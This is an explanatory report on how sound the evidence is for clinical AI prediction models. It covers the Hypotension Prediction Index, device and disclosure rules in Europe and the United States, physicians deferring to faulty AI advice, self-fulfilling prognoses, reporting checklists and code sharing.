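A recall doesn't necessarily take a device off the market, since the maker can often correct software with an update. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how many devices are faulty. Users have more chances to find a fault in a widely sold product, and a model that misses a few more patients than its maker claimed may never be recalled.

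### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. Edwards Lifesciences developed it, and the medical technology company BD has owned it since 2024. The software analyses the pressure trace from the patient's artery and gives a score from 0 to 100, with an alarm usually set at 85. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2018, for use alongside other information about the patient.

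*Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis* (Hatib et al., 2018) reported an AUROC of 0.97 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead and 0.95 for predicting it fifteen minutes ahead. The paper defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) objected to how the index's developers had chosen their test data. The developers took positive examples from the minutes before a hypotensive episode, whatever the pressure was then, but took negative examples only from half-hour stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75. The data could therefore include a patient with a pressure of 70 who went on to have hypotension, but not one who remained stable. As a result,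 any reading between 65 and 75 was a sure sign of coming hypotension in these data, which is not the case in an operating theatre.

In an invented example, an anaesthetist records 1,000 moments during surgery:

| Mean pressure now | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 75 mmHg | 30 | 70 |
| Above 75 mmHg | 10 | 890 |

A crude alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is 75 or lower would go off 100 times and be right 30 times, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%. If a researcher deletes the 70 stable moments with pressures between 65 and 75, the same alarm's PPV rises to 100% and its specificity rises from 93% to 100%. Both figures rise only because the deleted moments were all of the alarm's false alarms.

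Mulder and colleagues (2024) compared the index with a simple blood pressure threshold in patients having noncardiac surgery and found the two equally effective at predicting hypotension during surgery. An anaesthetist could get much the same warning by setting the ordinary monitor's blood pressure alarm in the low 70s (mmHg).

Davies and colleagues (2024), a team that included employees of the index's maker, Edwards, responded to the criticism in *Comparison of Differences in Cohort (Forwards) and Case Control (Backwards) Methodological Approaches*. They used data from 2,022 patients and included the borderline readings that the original study had left out. The AUROC five minutes ahead was 0.96 with the original method and 0.92 with the new one, which they still considered high. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that selection alone produced the score, but it doesn't show that the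 index is better than blood pressure, which can also have a high AUROC because most readings in a stable patient are far from the dangerous range.

Trials have tested whether using the index helps patients:

| Randomised trial | Patients analysed | Result with the index, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge and colleagues (2020), Amsterdam | 60 | Median time with hypotension was 8 minutes instead of 33 |
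| Maheshwari and colleagues (2020), Cleveland | 213 | No significant difference in hypotension |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues (2025), Spain | 917 | Moderate or severe kidney injury in 6.1% instead of 7.0%, not a significant difference |

The Amsterdam result shows that staff who get early warnings and a treatment plan can prevent hypotension. It doesn't show that they need this software, because the comparison group didn't have a plain blood pressure alarm set at a similar level. The largest trial found no clear protection for the kidneys, though it would take many more patients to confirm or rule out a difference as small as 0.9 percentage points.

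### Europe's device and AI rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, a notified body (an organisation that a government designates to assess devices) must check the maker's evidence. Some software that makers self-certified under the older, weaker rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions.

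Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 AI products on sale for radiology in Europe. When Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the review with 173 products, they found such evidence for about two-thirds. Much of this evidence concerns accuracy, not whether patients do better.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers will have to document where their data came from and how it was collected, which the developers of models built on the Kaggle stroke file could not do. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the part of the Act that applies to them directly.

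Rules are also of limited use if developers don't know about them. According to Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025), Joseph Alderman, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues pointed out that many developers in Britain don't realise their software is a medical device.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient record software in the United States, and 96% of hospitals there had certified software in 2021. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive model with such software has had to give users 31 facts about the model. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes, these include who built and funded the model, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how the vendor validated it, and how well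 it performs.

The rule set no minimum accuracy, but it gave hospitals information they could check. A careful buyer of Epic's first sepsis model might have learned from a sheet like this that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes.

On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised its repeal of the disclosure rule. The repeal takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the rule is still in force in early December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification requirements and removed only 14, but it adopted its proposal for predictive models in full. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will also no longer have to show that they manage the models' risks.

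ONC explained its reasons in the proposal, published in the Federal Register in December 2025. It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at any of the facts, and vendors had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. When ONC introduced the rule, it estimated that better choices of sepsis model alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now saw no sign of those savings. It also accepted the vendors' complaint that competitors outside the certification programme could sell similar AI without disclosing anything.

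The lack of evidence is a weak argument against the rule, which had been in force for less than a year, and there is no public record when a hospital committee reads a fact sheet and rejects a model. According to Nonalgorithmic, most people who commented on the proposal opposed this part of it, and some pointed out that the main readers of the fact sheets are a hospital's purchasing and safety teams, not doctors at the bedside. The complaint about unequal treatment is fairer, but it could equally justify extending the rule to the other companies, which ONC says it doesn't have the authority to do.

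Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital with only one realistic choice of record system has little bargaining power.

### How many hospitals test models themselves?

Many American hospitals say they test models on their own patients. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got them from their electronic health record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% reported checking the models' accuracy on local data and 44% reported checking for bias.

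ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025) reports higher figures for 2024. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after it went live. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully say yes whether it had carefully studied thousands of patients or only looked briefly at a vendor's dashboard.

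Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models if they had healthy finances, belonged to a larger system or developed their own models. Small, rural and independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all. In ONC's 2024 figures, 86% of hospitals in a system used it, compared with 37% of independent ones.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely, even if they can afford the testing. Suppose one treats 50 patients with sepsis a year and its model detects 30 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. After a year of careful record-keeping, the hospital couldn't tell whether the model misses a quarter of its sepsis patients or half of them. It would have to pool its data with other hospitals or rely on somebody else's test.

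### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that requirements cost money and delay useful tools. ONC estimates the savings from its whole package of changes at $1.55 billion, only part of which comes from the disclosure rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, expects the changes to help developers and healthcare providers. Delay can also harm patients. Stricter enforcement might have kept Epic's first sepsis model out of MetroHealth, where its alerts sped up treatment.

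Official review doesn't guarantee a sound test. The FDA reviewed the Hypotension Prediction Index, but outside researchers still had to point out the problem with its test data. Alderman, who wants better oversight, warns that regulators could "build barriers so high" that nobody can develop better models.

The case for stricter rules is strongest for products that many hospitals buy. A vendor has the training data and can pay for one good validation. Otherwise, hundreds of hospitals would each have to repeat the work, and the smallest can't do it reliably. Patients can't make the choice themselves because they usually don't know a model is scoring them. Alderman told Future Medicine that for many models there isn't enough data to be confident that they work and are safe.

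Requiring a randomised trial for every risk score would be slow and expensive, and could leave hospitals using older scores that are no better tested. Requiring a vendor to state what data it used and how well the model performed costs far less, because a competent vendor has to know those things anyway.

Regulators can also let a product into use gradually and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

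Such a trial period can miss rare errors. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, that limit falls to about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but a sepsis model that scores hundreds of thousands of patients would need a much larger test before anyone relaxed the checks.

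## What harm can follow when the evidence is wrong?

An unsound model harms patients only by changing what someone does, and that person is usually a doctor. The American exemption for decision-support software relies on doctors to notice bad advice, but in most experiments that tested this, many doctors failed to notice it.

### Do doctors notice when a model is wrong?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. Half the patients were labelled, supposedly by an AI system, as highly sensitive to a new drug, and the other half as not highly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

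The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Working drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
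| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

By the usual standards of psychology, the labels had a large effect on who got the drug (Cohen's d of 0.91 and 0.95) and a medium-sized effect on the ratings (0.70 and 0.69). Cohen's d here is the average difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

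The physicians' choices limited the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only three untreated for comparison. In the second, they left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and most of those recovered anyway, which was enough to rule out a large treatment effect.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system had been validated. This excuses their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

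Doctors also follow bad advice about diseases they know. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from written cases. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray it had used. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, didn't help. This weakens the case for a rule that exempts software because doctors can review the basis for its advice.

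Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Training in AI may not be enough. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour AI course. Those given ChatGPT answers with planted errors still did significantly worse than those given answers without them.

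Intensive care doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, 38 doctors each reviewed six cases of sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw an AI recommendation, which was unsafe in two of the six cases. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. A researcher playing the nurse tried to change their minds and succeeded with only two doctors, both junior.

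These doctors had several advantages over the physicians in the online experiments. They knew the disease, had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, and knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a subtler error would be harder to catch.

The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a real system made 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe. Doctors who behaved this way would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Refusing many of those safe ones might do no harm, since doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis. But if the system were better than its users, the refusals would cancel much of its benefit.

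### From a bad prediction to a patient

A faulty model can deprive patients of treatment they need. In 2018 Britain introduced the Transplant Benefit Score to help decide who gets a donated liver. NHSBT, the public body that manages transplants, defines the score as a patient's predicted five-year survival with a transplant minus their predicted survival without one. Attia, Rowe and colleagues ran the formula on simulated patients with liver disease, then added cancer to their records (*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, 2023). Adding cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver, because the formula predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer.

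In a hypothetical example, the formula predicts that a patient will live for 1,500 days with a transplant and 500 days without one, a benefit of 1,000 days. If a cancer diagnosis wrongly raises the predicted survival without a transplant to 1,000 days, the calculated benefit falls to 500 days and the liver goes to somebody else.

In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer left the waiting list because of death or deterioration 1.58 times as often as patients with liver disease alone (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). Cancer can progress whatever a patient's score, so the formula may not account for the whole difference. Younger patients may also have been disadvantaged. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were. Short-term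 deaths on the waiting list still fell overall after the scheme began, so a formula can benefit patients overall even if it works badly for some groups.

Models can also lead doctors to give treatment that does no good. In the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians gave an average of 34 or 35 doses of a useless drug. With a real drug, those patients would have risked side effects without any benefit, and some might have missed a treatment that worked. The Duke trial patients received real chemotherapy chosen by worthless predictors, though they would have had some form of chemotherapy anyway.

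Staff who get frequent false alarms can learn to ignore the true ones. Most alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were false, and at the University of Michigan's hospital it caught only a third of sepsis cases. If tired staff there responded to a random half of its alerts, they would find only one sepsis case in six through those alerts.

Staff who respond to false alerts lose time they could have spent on other patients. At ten minutes each, Michigan's 6,128 falsely flagged patients would have taken up about 1,000 hours in under a year. Hospitals can also waste money. For example, one that buys the Hypotension Prediction Index may be paying for a warning that its ordinary blood pressure monitors could give.

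### Predictions that make themselves come true

A hospital that compares a model's predictions with what happens to patients can still fail to detect that the model is harmful if the predictions influence treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its terminally ill patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps treating only the patients with the better prognosis. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier, so those patients lose their radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond to it. These are invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, where the centre treats anyone with a predicted survival above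 50%:

| | Predicted survival | Alive at six months when everyone was treated | Alive at six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Withdrawing treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours leads to twenty more deaths within six months. The model had always ranked these patients lower for expected survival, so the additional deaths make its ranking more accurate and raise its AUROC.

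A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for these patients and only 20% survived. But the centre might conclude that the model was out of date and retrain it. The new version would predict 20% and be perfectly calibrated, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that has no effect on those patients.

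The proofs cover a simple situation in which the model divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only the group above a threshold. If the treated group has the better prognosis, and the treatment doesn't make either group worse, the AUROC can't fall after launch. Using the model still harms patients if doctors have withdrawn a treatment that was helping them. This can happen however accurate the model was before launch, so even a flawless external validation can't rule it out.

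Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad news therefore depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |
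| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |

A model's AUROC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack. The two groups' outcomes are now more similar, so the AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might switch it off.

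In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling predictions can occur without unusually strong treatment effects. Their proofs do not cover the more common situation, in which doctors at a hospital already treated some patients and not others.

Doctors faced the same problem long before machine learning. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe brain damage, his family agrees to withdraw life support, and he dies, so nobody will find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

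The evidence is mixed on how often doctors withdraw life support from patients who would have recovered. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, refers to patients with brain injuries who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation. But *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis. That study combined several tests and usually observed patients for at least seven days, so its result is less reassuring about faster decisions.

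### How many patients have unsound models injured?

There seems to be no reliable count of patients harmed. Most of the public evidence shows only that a model of doubtful accuracy influenced patients' care or could have. The lawsuit over the Duke trials ended without a finding on injury, and device recall figures cover faulty products, not injured people. The British liver figures come closer to measuring harm because they include deaths, but they can't be used to identify a patient who died because of the score.

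Comparing outcomes with and without a tool provides better evidence. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use. This case shows that such harm can happen, but not how common it is.

Harm is hard to trace to a model because the patients are already ill. When someone with sepsis dies, sepsis alone can explain the death. The medical record shows what the doctor ordered, but not necessarily whether a risk score influenced the order. When the model fails to flag a patient, there is no alert to investigate.

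The harm may also be too small for any one hospital to detect. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients with sepsis a year and 75 die. A bad model raises the death rate from 15% to 16%, which means five more deaths. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about eight in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase. If 500 such hospitals used the model, it would cause 2,500 extra deaths a year. Investigators looking at individual cases would find few clear injuries, however many deaths the model had caused.

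### The cost of refusing a model that works

Patients who miss out on a good model are even harder to identify. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their lists included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without AI help and 74.6% with it. That is one more correct diagnosis for every eight consultations, though the confidence interval runs from about one in four to one in 37. If real consultations showed a similar gain, a clinic that refused the tool would miss many diagnoses, and nobody would attribute them to that decision.

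Doctors can also lose the benefit of a good model by overruling it. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* reports that, of 359 cases in which a physician disagreed with an AI system that was right, 170 still ended in an error.

The Michigan trial allows a rough comparison of the two risks. The sound model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. For a hospital that adopted models without testing them, the gains and losses in accuracy would roughly cancel out if about one in five models were as bad as the biased ones, since 0.2 × 11.3 is close to 0.8 × 2.9. The researchers made those models bad on purpose, so an ordinary unsound model may do less harm, and the hospital could then tolerate a larger share of them. Testing each model first would avoid most of the risk, but patients would go without the good ones in the meantime.

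## Do reporting rules and shared code catch unsound studies?

Before anyone tries a study's model on new patients, an editor or a hospital can check whether the authors report the facts a reader needs, whether the methods were sound, and whether the code does what the paper describes. A study can pass any one of these checks and fail another. Outsiders can check the code only if the authors release it.

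### What each checklist can catch

A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a study must state. The main one for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, whose 27 items include where the patients came from, how the team handled missing data and how many patients had the outcome. Authors meet an item by supplying the information, even if it reveals a flaw in the study. They can meet the items on code and protocols by stating that the code isn't available and that they had no protocol. Collins and colleagues, who developed the guideline, say it is not a tool for appraising quality.

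Reviewers can judge a study's quality with PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how a team built its model and 18 about how the team tested it. Reviewers answer each question on a scale from yes to no, or record that the paper gives no information. They then rate four areas (patients, predictors, outcome and analysis) as a low, high or unclear concern. A single "no" doesn't automatically make an area a high concern, so two reviewers can agree on every answer and still give different ratings.

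PROBAST+AI assesses how a model was built separately from how it was tested, because the two can differ in quality. One team may build a poor model from too few patients, and another may then test it carefully enough that the model's low score is reliable.

In REFORMS, a list of 32 questions for machine learning studies in any science, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask authors to state which population their claim is about and explain why their data are a suitable sample of it. The list's 19 writers include Michael Roberts and Gilles Vandewiele, who had already documented errors in studies of COVID-19 imaging and preterm birth, respectively.

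A model info sheet covers only data leakage. Authors answer its 21 questions to argue that the test data stayed separate at every step, that each input is legitimate, and that the test patients represent the people the claim is about. TRIPOD-LLM, which Jack Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, adapts TRIPOD+AI for studies of large language models. Its 19 main items include the model's version and the prompts.

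| Checklist | An error it can expose | An error that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors don't say who collected their data, as in many of the Kaggle stroke papers | A serious flaw that the authors describe openly |
| PROBAST+AI | A predictor that doctors record only once they suspect the disease | Altered outcomes, as in the Duke data |
| REFORMS | A test sample that leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose | A mistake in the code that the authors haven't noticed |
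| Model info sheet | Oversampling before the split, as in the preterm birth studies | A wrong answer that nobody can check against the code |
| TRIPOD-LLM | A missing model version or prompt | Test questions hidden in undisclosed training data |

### One flawed study, two verdicts

Suppose a team builds a model that predicts kidney injury after surgery. The team has 900 patient records from one hospital and drops 300 that are incomplete. Of the remaining 600 patients, 48 had a kidney injury. The team starts with 60 possible predictors and picks the ten that best match the outcome in all 600 patients before splitting the data. It then tests the model on 180 patients, 14 of whom had a kidney injury. In its paper, the team accurately reports all of these steps and the resulting AUROC of 0.93.

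| What the team did | TRIPOD+AI: did the authors report it? | PROBAST+AI: was it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Used a visit from a kidney specialist as a predictor, though specialists usually come after a doctor suspects an injury | Yes, including when the visits took place | No, the predictor isn't available when the model is meant to run |
| Chose predictors using all 600 patients | Yes | No, information from the test patients leaked into training |
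| Dropped 300 patients with incomplete records | Yes, with the reason | No, the remaining patients may differ from the rest |
| Tested the model on 14 patients with kidney injury | Yes, with the numbers | No, the sample is too small |
| Measured only the AUROC | Yes, with a reason for choosing it | No, nobody checked calibration |

The paper does well on TRIPOD+AI, but any competent reviewer using PROBAST+AI would rate its test as having a high risk of bias. TRIPOD+AI still helped, because the reviewer could find the flaws only by reading about them in the paper.

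If a study team doesn't report when the specialists visited or when the team chose the predictors, the paper loses marks on TRIPOD+AI. But on PROBAST+AI, the reviewer has to answer "no information" to the questions about timing and leakage, so these two faults are rated "unclear" instead of "high" risk. A team can therefore get a milder rating for a fault by not mentioning it, so readers have good reason to treat "unclear" as a warning.

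In a third version, the researchers report that they chose the predictors using only the training patients. They believe this, but a line in their script loads the wrong file. The paper now passes the question on leakage, and only someone who reads or reruns the code can find the error.

### Do researchers follow the guidelines?

Adherence to reporting guidelines is generally poor, even in prominent journals. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (Hameed, Dwyer-Hemmings and colleagues, 2025) examined 140 papers published in three leading radiology journals between December 2022 and May 2023. All used regression, so they fell under the original TRIPOD guideline of 2015. Only six cited it, and the median paper met 57% of the applicable items.

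That percentage gives every item the same weight. Only 2% of the papers met the item on the title, usually because the title didn't make clear that the paper was about prediction, and this does little harm. Only 19% explained how missing data were handled and 20% met the item on sample size, and these gaps matter much more. Two papers with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how well a reader can judge them.

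Reporting scores for machine learning papers vary by subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60% in 28 studies of cancer patients. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reports an average of 28% for machine learning papers and 38% for papers using conventional statistics. The COVID-19 comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewers scored the two groups on different checklists, and many of the machine learning teams probably published before TRIPOD+AI existed. Reviewers also lacked a standard way to score adherence to TRIPOD+AI until *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offered one, which should make later reviews easier to compare.

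Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, looked for a change after the guideline's publication in April 2024. He compared abstracts about AI models in orthopaedic surgery from the 18 months before and the 18 months after:

| The abstract states | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Which performance measures the team used | 96.7% | 98.4% |
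| How many patients took part and how many had the outcome | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| A confidence interval for the model's performance | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| A registration number | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all four criteria. The sample is large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about five percentage points in the reporting of confidence intervals. The reporting of patient and outcome counts could have changed by anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 15 points, so the guideline may have had some effect on it. Singh scored every abstract alone and did not read the full papers. Many of the later authors must have finished their studies before the guideline came out.

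Journals may improve reporting by making a checklist compulsory. Hameed and colleagues found that only four of the 96 *European Radiology* papers in the sample cited TRIPOD, which the journal advised authors to consult but didn't require. Singh cites evidence from other guidelines that reporting improves more when editors require a completed checklist than when a journal only endorses one. But authors can fill in a checklist badly. Only one of the 140 radiology papers included a completed TRIPOD checklist, and that paper scored 52%, below the median.

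Better reporting also wouldn't correct flaws in the studies. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, rates the reporting as good in 41 of 75 studies, but only three of the 75 had tested a model prospectively. In *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, another 2026 review, every study had a high or unclear risk of bias.

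### Errors that readers could not have seen

The best evidence for checking code comes from political science. Several papers had claimed that complex machine learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older method. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on civil war prediction and found 12 that tested a model on held-out data and released all their code and data. They checked the code for errors, corrected any they found, and reran the analyses.

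Four of the 12 papers had leakage, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One team filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two teams reused a dataset whose gaps other researchers had filled in that way, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Correcting the leakage removed the advantage in three of the papers. In the other, it shrank the gap in AUROC between the complex model and logistic regression from 0.14 to 0.01.

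All four papers had appeared in leading journals. In the 2022 preprint of their study, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Users of PROBAST+AI would probably have missed them too, because they normally work from the published text. Four in 12 isn't an error rate for the field, since teams that release everything may be more careful than others.

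Open data also let Kapoor and Narayanan check a paper without leakage. The paper reported an AUROC of 0.85 with no confidence interval, from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated an interval of 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with in the paper.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that model info sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four papers. But they already knew what the errors were, so their test was easier than the one a busy referee faces. A team that doesn't realise it has filled in missing values incorrectly may also give a confident wrong answer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on a sheet without code and data, and that a false answer could reassure a referee. They argue that the sheets are still useful because referees seldom have time to rerun an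 analysis, and a specific written claim is easier to challenge than an omission.

### The dispute over Google's breast screening model

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that an AI system could read screening mammograms better than radiologists. On past scans from Britain and the United States, the system produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than the original readings. The team did not release the code, saying that it depended on Google's internal tools and hardware and that their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system.

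Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, which *Nature* published that October. They pointed out that Google's paper left out settings needed to train the networks, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts a model's parameters. They rejected the argument about internal tools because researchers can package software to run on other machines. They also wanted Google to release the trained model, which outsiders could have tried on their own mammograms without seeing Google's patient data.

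McKinney and colleagues replied that they had built much of the system from publicly available components. They did not own the scans and could not share them, although other researchers could apply for access to the British collection. They were also reluctant to release the trained model, because its parameters might reveal information about the patients in the training data and because it was unclear who would be liable if somebody used it on patients. They added that companies need to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it.

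*Nature* then published an addendum that gave more detail on how the team had trained the system but did not include the training code or the trained model. In November 2022 Google licensed its mammography technology to iCAD, a company that sells breast screening software.

The critics were partly right, since the authors would have had little to put in an addendum if the original description had been complete. Privacy is a good reason to withhold scans but a weaker one to withhold code. The commercial argument is honest, but accepting it means readers have to take more of the result on trust. None of this shows the result was wrong, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues did not claim to have found an error. Access to the trained model would have been more useful to a hospital than the code.

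### Code policies and data that stay in one place

Some journals now have rules on code, including *The BMJ*, which introduced one in May 2024. A rule that only requires authors to state whether their code is available will change little, because they can comply by saying it is not. Of ten appendicitis studies that Bašković and Pogorelić appraised, two had open code or data, and both came from one research group.

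Even complete code can't expose every error. Anyone who read the invented script carefully would see that it loads the wrong file, but reading the code would not reveal the reversed outcomes in the Duke data, because that fault was in the data file.

Hospitals often can't publish patient records, but they can let outsiders analyse them in a secure system that doesn't allow copying. OpenSAFELY, a platform for general practice records in England, works this way. Researchers write their programs using made-up records, and the platform runs the programs on the real ones. The researchers receive summary results, which staff check for anything that could identify a patient. The code is public, so another team can inspect the analysis and apply to run it again.

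A variation is to keep only the test data secret. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that fields adopt this arrangement from machine learning competitions where possible. An independent organiser holds the test patients' data, teams submit finished models, and the organiser scores them all in the same way. Teams can't use the test data to choose their predictors because they never see it. But the test data can still contain inputs that reveal the diagnosis, or the same shortcuts as the training data, so the organiser has to check for those.

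### Plans registered in advance

A team can also publish its plan before it begins the analysis. The plan specifies the outcome, the patients, the data split and the measure of success, so readers can see whether the team changed any of them later. Shared code may not reveal such changes, because a team that tries five random splits and reports the best one can release correct code for that split alone.

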